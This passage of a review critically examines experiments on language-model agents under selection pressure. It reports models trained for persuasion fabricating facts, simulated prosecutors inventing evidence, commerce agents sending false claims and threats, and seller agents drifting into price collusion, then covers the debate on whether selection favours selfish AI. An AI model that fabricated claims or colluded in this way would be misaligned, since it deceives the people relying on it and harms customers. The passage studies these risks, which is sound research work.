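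The remedies also differ. Advice can influence an agent that reflects on its behaviour, and the honest advice did reduce the share of turns with false claims. Advice could not have helped in the token market, where no agent was deciding how to adapt. The two processes can also work together. An agent might write itself a more misleading prompt and win more work with it, and other operators might then copy the prompt without knowing how it came about.

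### Models trained to please an audience

The other experiment changed the models' weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character compared two messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked one of the messages.

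El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event. The researchers discard the less popular one and train the model to reproduce the other, along with the reasoning that led to it. This resembles selection, but it acts on messages rather than agents, and only one model changes. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The model can then learn which parts of a message worked, which cannot be learned from the audience's choice alone.

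The next table gives the share of messages that a GPT-4o classifier flagged for each problem, with the relative change in brackets. The researchers checked 1,024 messages per task.

| Problem | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
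| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
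| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The labels sound worse than some of the behavior they cover. "Disinformation" means any number that does not appear in the source, whether or not it is true. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false.

Many of the large percentages also describe small numbers of messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation corresponds to about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's flagged posts instead fell from about 80 to 57 while its popularity grew.

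### Did the falsehoods win the audience?

El and Zou call the pattern a bargain in which models become more successful but less aligned. They measured success by having each trained model compete with its untrained version and calculating how far its win rate exceeded 50%. Llama gained about 6 percentage points in sales, and Qwen gained up to 7.5 points on social media. But in sales, Qwen gained only 0.08 points while its misrepresentation rose by 57%.

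The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater by combining results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

By a rough calculation, the flagged falsehoods could explain only a small part of the gains in win rate. Text feedback added flagged disinformation to 3.13% of Qwen's social media posts. Even if each of these posts would otherwise have won half its contests and now won all of them, they would add only about 1.6 points to the win rate, about a fifth of the actual gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the figure is 0.16 points out of 5.9. The classifier may have missed subtler exaggeration, but most of the gain probably came from style or from emphasis on the right details.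 Fabrication looks more like a trait that rises along with persuasiveness than the main cause of it.

Results with a second audience support this view. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, the trained models gained about as much popularity as before, or more. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%, so models can become more popular without every kind of harm increasing.

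El and Zou also tested whether persuasion carried over to people. Participants compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes the answers are independent, but they came from 38 people who judged the same products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

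At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have contained a flagged misrepresentation. The test therefore shows that these pitches appeal to people, but it doesn't show that people reward the model's falsehoods.

### What a judge who can check would change

Agents in both experiments faced no penalty for lying. The arena's client never found out what it had bought, and the simulated customers saw two pitches but never the product. To find out whether hidden information caused the rise in deception, researchers would have to run the same contest with a judge who can verify claims and with one who cannot. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, unlike the simulated customers, have outside knowledge and can penalise fabrication.

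In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can identify invented facts. With a stubborn juror, who starts out only 10% convinced of guilt, training raised fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six.

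The models fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training with the stubborn one. A judge who is merely harder to convince can therefore lead to more fabrication. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of each case. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success.

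In another version, the reward fell each time the auditor found a misaligned tactic, meaning a deceptive or coercive one. The number of these tactics per case fell by more than half, with coercion declining more than distortion and fabrication. The models still became about a quarter more persuasive, far less than the gain without the penalty. Teaching the models to recognise their own fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but the number of misaligned tactics barely changed. This suggests that the reward matters more than the ability to recognise fabrications. However, the study has no rival agents, and the auditor does the checking during training, so it does not test a market with better-informed customers.

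Often, no auditor will have a complete list of the evidence. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) avoids the need for such an auditor by using peer prediction, which scores a model's answers against those of other models instead of against the truth. With this method, a model with only 135 million parameters was enough to reverse most of the accuracy loss caused by earlier training in deception.

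Competing agents can make false claims even when their rivals are able to check some of the facts. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents could see each other's prices and stock, and their instructions did not mention deception. Even so, 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and false claims were the most common of these. A model's earning power did not predict how often it sent such emails.

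*LLM eBay* (2026) simulates trade in fine-tuned models and compares markets with and without verification. But 40% of providers are set to exaggerate from the start, so the simulation cannot show whether agents would learn to exaggerate.

The closest match to the missing experiment is *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates two markets where GPT-4o plays both the sellers and the buyers. A seller earns $4 on a good product and $6 on a poor one that it advertises as good, while the deceived buyer loses $4. Buyers in the first market can only leave ratings, while sellers in the second can also back a claim with a warrant, which is a deposit of $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who finds the claim false can pay $1 to challenge it and receive the deposit. The seller then loses $2 on the sale, so lying under a warrant earns less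 than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such sales.

Over five runs of each market, warrants reduced the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by almost a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Buyers discover the true quality after the purchase in both markets, so the experiment changes what a seller loses when caught while the chance of being caught stays the same.

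Lei and colleagues also ran markets in which sellers could talk to each other and received messages about financial pressure. Warrants almost eliminated counterfeit sales when the messages concerned platform fees or debt, but made little difference when they concerned a price war (8.0 counterfeit sales, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone). Yet even with ratings alone, every market with these messages had fewer than 10 counterfeit sales, compared with 14.0 in the original market with warrants. Lei and colleagues note this contrast but do not explain it, so the messages or the conversation may have mattered as much as the warrants. The sellers adapted through memory, and nobody copied successful sellers or removed failing ones, so the experiments did not test whether warrants would also stop deceptive sellers from spreading through a population.

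## When does selection produce cooperation, and whom does it serve?

Selection spreads the most successful behaviors, and in some simulations generosity is more successful than selfishness. In populations of language-model agents, selfish agents sometimes die out and sometimes take over. The outcome depends largely on whether an agent's partners can find out how it behaved before and respond accordingly. The same ability helps sellers keep their prices high, so cooperation among agents can come at their customers' expense.

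### Why giving can pay

In the donor game, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another receives 2. Each gift raises their combined total by 1, but the donor loses 1. If nobody reacts to what a donor does, an agent that never gives will always earn more than one that gives.

This changes if the same two agents meet again. Suppose each can give to the other in every round, and each stops giving for good once the other refuses. While both give, each gains 1 per round. An agent that refuses gets 2 in that round and nothing afterwards. If w is the chance of another round, an agent that keeps giving can expect to gain 1/(1 − w) in total, which is more than 2 if w is above 1/2. Biologists call this kind of cooperation direct reciprocity.

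Agents that never meet the same partner twice can also gain by giving, if later partners know what they did earlier. This is called indirect reciprocity, or cooperation through reputation. Suppose a donor gives up 1 to provide 2 to the recipient, and donors refuse anyone they know refused last time. If a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q, an agent that refuses saves 1 now and loses 2q on average later, so giving is better when q is above 1/2. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite the general condition, qb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient and c is what the donor gives up.

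The probability q describes what agents know about each other from visible records, and it plays the same role as the detection probability in the sellers' market. If b/c is 2, hiding more than half of the records makes refusal profitable.

Donors also have to act on the record. If only a share s of them refuse agents with a bad record, an agent that refuses to give loses 2qs, and even with every record visible it does better by refusing once s is below 1/2. Agents that give to everyone can push s below that level. They do as well as stricter donors as long as everybody gives, so their numbers can grow by chance until selfish newcomers prosper. Donors who refuse a selfish agent also get a bad record. Stable norms therefore need to treat such refusals as justified, which requires knowing how the recipient had behaved.

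A population in which nobody gives is also stable, because a lone giver loses 1 each time and gets nothing back. As in the sellers' market, the outcome can depend on the population's starting mix of strategies.

### The donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes had twelve agents play this game for twelve rounds. Each agent started with 10 units and wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. In each round, the program paired agents who had not met before, and the donor in each pair chose how much to give. The recipient got twice that amount. If everyone always gave everything, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units, compared with 10 if nobody gave.

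Donors saw what share of the recipient's resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on up to three steps back. At the end of each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and modified those strategies to make their own. Each of three models was tested in five runs of ten generations, and all the agents in a run used the same model.

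Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. Several Gemini runs improved before donations collapsed. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open with a donation of 20%, and one in the tenth planned to open with 6%.

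Claude improved in only three of the five runs, though Vallinder and Hughes call the improvement reliable. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. This fits the idea of a tipping point, although chance alone would separate the runs this cleanly one time in ten.

Selection may not be the main cause of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may therefore have pushed its population in one direction by rewriting the advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and Pilgrim and colleagues addressed it in their markets with a neutral control. A similar control here would pick the six survivors at random. If Claude's donations still rose, the way Claude revises advice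 would be the cause.

The best evidence that reputation mattered is that when donors saw only the recipient's last gift, rather than a longer record, cooperation grew less with Claude and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 made no qualitative difference. This agrees with the theory, because every recipient's last gift was visible after the first round, so q was 1 and any multiplier above 1 was enough for cooperation.

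In another version, a donor could spend some of its wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. More Claude runs improved substantially in this version, but Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so the punishment itself can hardly explain their gains. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

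### Pairs that play a thousand rounds

Newer models also cooperate under selection when they play the same partner repeatedly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, and every match lasted 1,000 rounds.

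The strategies then competed in populations of twelve agents. The program repeatedly copied an agent, favouring those with high payoffs, and removed another, until all had the same attitude. Each condition had 500 runs. Selection worked against aggression in every case. When the population began with four agents of each attitude, aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. When it began with eight aggressive agents, aggression won between 12% and 65% of the time, compared with an expected 67%.

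The results for GPT-5.4 Mini show why. Under the plainest prompt, its cooperative strategies earned 3.0 per round with each other. Its aggressive strategies earned only about 1.1 per round against cooperative ones, because the cooperative strategies soon stopped cooperating.

Errors weaken this defence. In some conditions, the program reversed each move with 10% probability, so a cooperator sometimes appeared to defect and its partner retaliated. Starting from an aggressive majority, aggression then won between 52% and 77% of the time. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only ten points above chance. For nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, aggression still won less often than expected by chance. The errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperating and gave aggression little advantage.

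*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four dilemmas, including one where a player pays 1 to give the other 2. All the models consistently refused to cooperate in single encounters. The researchers then added rules that make cooperation rational, such as repeated play or access to a partner's history, and applied replicator dynamics, a model of selection, to the payoffs. Selection increased cooperation under these rules, but cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed.

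### Large groups of anonymous users

Willis and colleagues simulated the opposite situation, in which no agent can tell who failed to cooperate. The 512 users in their imitation model choose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, each with a Collective or a Selfish attitude. Each language model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude. The agents play in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds, and after each round they learn only how many others cooperated.

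There are three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half contribute.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock with restraint or intensively. The stock regrows, but one round of intensive harvesting by everybody destroys it for good.

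Users may imitate a peer after every four games. A user who does so gets a new strategy of the same kind as the peer's, not a copy of the peer's code. Small random changes keep every option available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
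|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Without selection, about half the users would be Collective, because random changes favour neither attitude. Selection therefore worked against the Collective attitude almost everywhere, but far more strongly in large groups.

Part of the reason is that contributors get less back in larger groups. In the public goods game, each contributed unit produces 2 units, which the group shares equally. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 0.5 units and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses 0.97. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 throughout, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of group size from that of the smaller return. A test could separate them by raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64,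 which would bring the contributor's loss back to 0.5.

Willis and colleagues offer another explanation, group selection. Some small groups consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and these groups do very well. If half the population is Collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of 4, but practically never in groups of 64. However, their own check gives this explanation little support. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, lucky groupings mattered less, yet the Collective share in small groups barely changed (40% in the public goods game, 54% in the common pool). It may matter more that contributing loses a player less in a small group, or that one player's choice is easier to notice among four.

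The attitude that users copy is also a poor guide to what their agents do. In small common-pool groups, Gemini's strategies preserved the stock fairly well even under the Selfish instruction. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to payoffs, the Collective share in these groups fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose slightly, from 91% to 94%, because 87% of users had moved to Gemini's Selfish strategies. In the public goods game, the same change reduced the Collective share from 40% to 18% and, as expected, lowered welfare from 65% to 49%.

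### Selfish agents in a society of hunters

In *Why Are We Moral?*, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), selfish agents did badly even though they could rob their neighbours. The simulation places eight GPT-5-mini agents in a prehistoric society where they gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, fight and have offspring. Two agents care only about themselves, two care about their relatives, two help those who help others in return, and two help everyone. Offspring inherit their parent's moral type unchanged, so selection acts only on the four types the researchers supplied.

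The researchers ran the simulation 20 times under four conditions and recorded which types still had living members at step 80. More than one type could survive in a run.

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
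| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs and universal helpers in 12. Hunting large animals is safer and more productive in a team, but selfish agents found few partners. When food was scarce, some of them also attacked one another.

No selfish agents survived in the condition that hid the labels for agents' moral types. Agents could still see and remember who had robbed or attacked whom, so they soon recognised the selfish ones. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to work with it. Universal helpers avoided this mistake because they did not need to judge anyone.

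Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal helpers do best when judging others takes a lot of time or effort. The hidden-type runs suggest this, but reciprocal agents survived more often when there was less time to talk, and each condition had only four runs, so a difference of one run means little. There is better evidence that selfish agents do poorly overall, but part of that result follows from the design. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, and the researchers defined selfish agents as ones that have offspring and then neglect them. A copied prompt works immediately without any care, so selfish AI agents don't have this disadvantage.

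### Survival pressure and mate choice

Harsher conditions might push agents to cooperate or to fight. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) tested whether cooperation peaks at moderate pressure. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents moved around a grid, gathering food, trading and attacking each other. Each turn used up a fixed amount of every agent's food, and agents that ran out died.

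| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Trade peaked at a cost of 5, but that result comes from a single run. Trade fell at a cost of 7 mostly because the game was shorter. The agents there still made 0.40 trades per turn, compared with 0.48 at the peak and about 0.19 at the lowest cost, and trading made up a larger share of their actions than at any other level. These figures suggest that desperate agents mostly kept cooperating but died early.

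Pasichnyk also replaced the threat of death with competition for mates. Eight agents could propose to have offspring and eight others could accept or refuse, while food cost only 2 per turn. There were no attacks, compared with 76 in one of the ordinary runs at that cost, and 12 of the 19 agents that lived survived to the end. But the agents made only 6 trades in 40 turns, about the same rate as before. The absence of attacks could also have other causes, since this was again a single run, on a smaller grid and for fewer turns, and the agents could send messages only in this run.

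The study shows how one model reacts to danger, but it provides little evidence about which behaviour would spread through selection. In the survival runs, agents died but nobody copied the survivors, and in the mate-choice run the three offspring inherited attributes such as strength, not strategies.

### What separates the outcomes

The next table sets the simulations side by side.

| Simulation | Group | What agents see of past conduct | Pressure | Base model | Outcome |
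|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 agents, new partner each round | Recipient's last gift and up to two earlier links | Poorer half replaced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Giving grew in 3 of 5 Claude runs, changed little with Gemini, fell with GPT-4o |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 12 agents, pairs for 1,000 rounds | All of the partner's moves, with or without errors | High earners copied more | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini models, GPT-5.4 Mini | Aggression lost ground without errors, and in most cases with them |
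| Willis and colleagues, small groups | 4 of 512 | Number of cooperators only | Partial preference for high earners | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Welfare of 57% to 91% |
| Willis and colleagues, large groups | 64 of 512 | Number of cooperators only | Same | Same | Selfish users dominate, welfare of 4% to 23% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 agents at the start | Recent acts, with types shown or hidden | Death and reproduction | GPT-5-mini | Selfish agents survived in 4 of 20 runs |
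| Pasichnyk | 16 agents at the start | Recent events and nearby agents | Death from hunger, no copying | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Most trades at medium pressure |

Cooperation did best where agents could withhold it from particular individuals. A player in a group of 64 who sees that 20 others did not contribute can stop contributing too, but this punishes the 43 contributors as much as the 20 non-contributors. In a pair, it punishes only the defector. Group size and visibility change together across most of these studies, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing them. Vallinder and Hughes provide the cleanest evidence on visibility, because they shortened the record and changed nothing else. No experiment has yet given Willis and colleagues' large groups a list of who had cooperated and a way to exclude those who had not.

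The effect of the base model depends on the game. GPT-5.4 Mini had opposite results in two of these studies. In pairs, it produced the most cooperative populations of the four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested, with cooperation winning up to 70% of the runs. In groups of 64, its Selfish version took over 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. This could be because its aggressive strategies hardly ever cooperate, which works badly against a partner who can retaliate but well in a large group that can't. A developer who tested the model only in pairs would have expected the wrong outcome in large groups.

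Stronger selection doesn't consistently favor or hinder cooperation either. It usually reduced the share of Collective users in anonymous groups, but it should help givers where agents that refuse to give lose later partners.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

In all these simulations, cooperation counts as good because it affects nobody outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes warn that cooperation isn't always good, for example when agents from different firms jointly manipulate prices. Two sellers that keep their prices high are in a kind of donor game. Each benefits its rival by giving up the sales it could win by undercutting, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

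A visible record of past behavior protects cartels as well as honest partners, because it lets sellers notice when a rival undercuts them. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 per period when both prices are high and 6 when both are competitive. A seller that undercuts earns 15 per period until the other notices and cuts its price for good. If the rival always notices at once, high prices last as long as the chance of another period is above 5/9 (56%). If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing each period, that chance must be above 5/7 (71%). If the rival never notices, undercutting is always more profitable.

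Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied whether repeated improvement of a prompt leads sellers to collude. Two GPT-5.2 agents, instructed to maximise profit, each sold one product for 30 periods. They could see each other's prices but not each other's costs, sales or profits, and they could not communicate. The agents shared an additional prompt, which was empty at first. After each round of four markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the shared prompt. Tian's instructions limited the prompt to general advice and prohibited using it as a secret channel.

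The advice became more specific over three rounds:

1. The first revision told the agents to think in terms of the gap between their price and their competitor's, and to back away from any "cliff", a price at which sales suddenly drop.
2. The second told them to follow a competitor's price upwards while keeping a steady discount or premium.
3. The third told them to avoid equal prices and avoid being the most expensive, and to stop experimenting once they had found a profitable position.

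None of this advice mentions an agreement. But if one seller raises its price and the other keeps a constant gap between their prices, both prices rise together, and neither seller uses the other's increase to take customers. The rule against equal prices removes a source of conflict, and by searching for cliffs together, both sellers learn how high they can raise prices.

The measured effect was smaller than the title suggests. The agents already charged more than the competitive price before anyone revised the prompt, and the revisions did not significantly change total profit. Each seller's profit moved closer to what it would be if a monopolist sold both products (p = 0.0303), and prices became steadier. That p-value comes from one of several comparisons on a handful of markets, though the pattern also appeared in four new markets. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can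 make collusion more orderly, but gives little evidence that it made customers pay more. Real competitors would also rarely share a prompt unless they bought their agents from the same supplier.

Tian's process revised prompts without copying or removing any agent, so it was not selection. Selection could favour the same advice if firms copied the prompts of profitable sellers, but the experiment did not test this.

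In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions that should affect collusion in theory. They measured how far prices set by agents based on DeepSeek-R1 rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
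| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |

Collusion weakened with four or five sellers, much as contributions did in Willis and colleagues' large groups, although three sellers charged even more than two. Unequal information, which would hurt two honest partners, helped customers here and cut the usual price increase by about two thirds. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect undercutting, so its threat to retaliate is a weaker deterrent.

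Unequal ability gave no such protection, because when a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices stayed almost as high as between models of equal ability.

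## Are deployed AI agents subject to natural selection?

In the arithmetic markets and the donor game, a researcher's program decided which agents to copy and which to remove. Outside the laboratory, developers, customers and platforms make those decisions, usually for reasons unrelated to evolution. People who debate whether the theory applies there mostly agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they disagree about whether selection by humans has the same dangerous effects as selection in the wild.

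### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. The most influential AI agents of the future are therefore likely to be selfish.

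Behaviour is "selfish" if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing the cubs would soon disappear.

The second premise rests on competition between firms and between countries. As AI agents become cheaper and more reliable than employees, firms give them more decisions and, after months without a mistake, stop checking their work. Firms also set different limits on their agents. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable. It will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. One careful developer cannot prevent this,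 because less careful developers will take its customers.

Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution sometimes produces altruism, for example between relatives or between partners who interact repeatedly, but argues that AI development is not one of those cases. His concern is how AI agents treat humans, so simulations in which agents learn to cooperate with each other do not refute his argument.

The paper mostly says that evolutionary forces "could" make agents selfish, and it allows that worldwide coordination might stop the process. The lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) go further, stating that future agents "will have selfish tendencies" and that some misalignment is inevitable. Premises about what evolution tends to do and what may become dominant support only the weaker claim, that agents could become selfish.

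### Dogs, lions and language models

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies the conditions: dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. On this view, Hendrycks establishes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

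Hendrycks ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little importance in evolutionary theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that it does not affect whether a population evolves, but they think it is crucial to which traits the population ends up with.

Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Language models are fully domesticated, since GPT-5, for example, did not come from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. For example, an army could fully control the reproduction of its AI systems and breed them to be lethal.

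Boudry and Friederich also treat natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and accumulate over many generations. In AI development, by contrast, firms borrow ideas from competitors, and engineers design large changes between versions and can partly predict their effects.

### Breeders and ecosystems

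Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, but they are far more worried about which kind of selection AI will undergo. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may emerge soon. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favors whatever spreads best.

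Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the examples from Müller and colleagues in detail. Tierra is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, though nobody set out to create them. At the other extreme, engineers use evolutionary methods to improve prompts and models against a benchmark. The disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem because the agents also get better at rewriting agents. Boudry answers that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

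| Case | What decides which variants spread | Who makes the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | The breeder's preferences | The breeder |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests that researchers chose | The researchers' program |
| Token market | Profit under the researchers' payment rule | The researchers' program |
| Agents for hire on a marketplace | Ratings, price and sales | Rival operators |
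| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | The programs themselves |

Pilgrim and colleagues' token market is a breeder scenario by this definition, but its agents ended up wrong nine times out of ten. Human control over reproduction therefore doesn't guarantee a useful result, even when nobody involved wants a bad one.

This does not contradict Boudry and Friederich, who deny only that such selection will produce selfish, power-seeking agents. But it means that refuting Hendrycks's conclusion would not rule out many other harms. Ramsey and Tao, in a 2026 paper that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, accept that evolutionary AI is dangerous but deny that selfishness is the reason. The token market is at least consistent with that position, because its agents pursued no interests of their own.

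### Selecting what nobody can see

Breeders could tame dogs because a dog that bites is easy to identify. Buyers of AI agents often have more trouble identifying harmful ones. Müller and colleagues object in their reply to Boudry that people can judge complex AI systems only by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 jobs. A client who tries it on 1,000 jobs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching even one such mistake, the client would need about 30,000 trial jobs. If the agent is slightly cheaper than a safe rival, most clients who run the 1,000-job test will choose it, even though they all want a safe agent. Over a million jobs, it will make about 100 disastrous mistakes.

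Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that people will probably see only the surface of AI systems and that this carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison shows that people can domesticate an animal without understanding its internal workings. But breeders could easily see the behaviour that mattered, such as aggression towards people, so the comparison doesn't show that domestication is possible when such behaviour is hidden.

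In the other historical examples, too, people could detect failures or estimate the risk of them. Boudry and Friederich note that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. They add that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation and with engineers able to estimate the risk of core damage. A plane crash is public, investigators find its cause, and passengers know which airline to avoid. By contrast, the client of a careless bookkeeping agent may learn of an error a year later and never trace it to the agent. In the sellers' market, honest agents lost whenever detection was too unlikely, even though every buyer preferred them.

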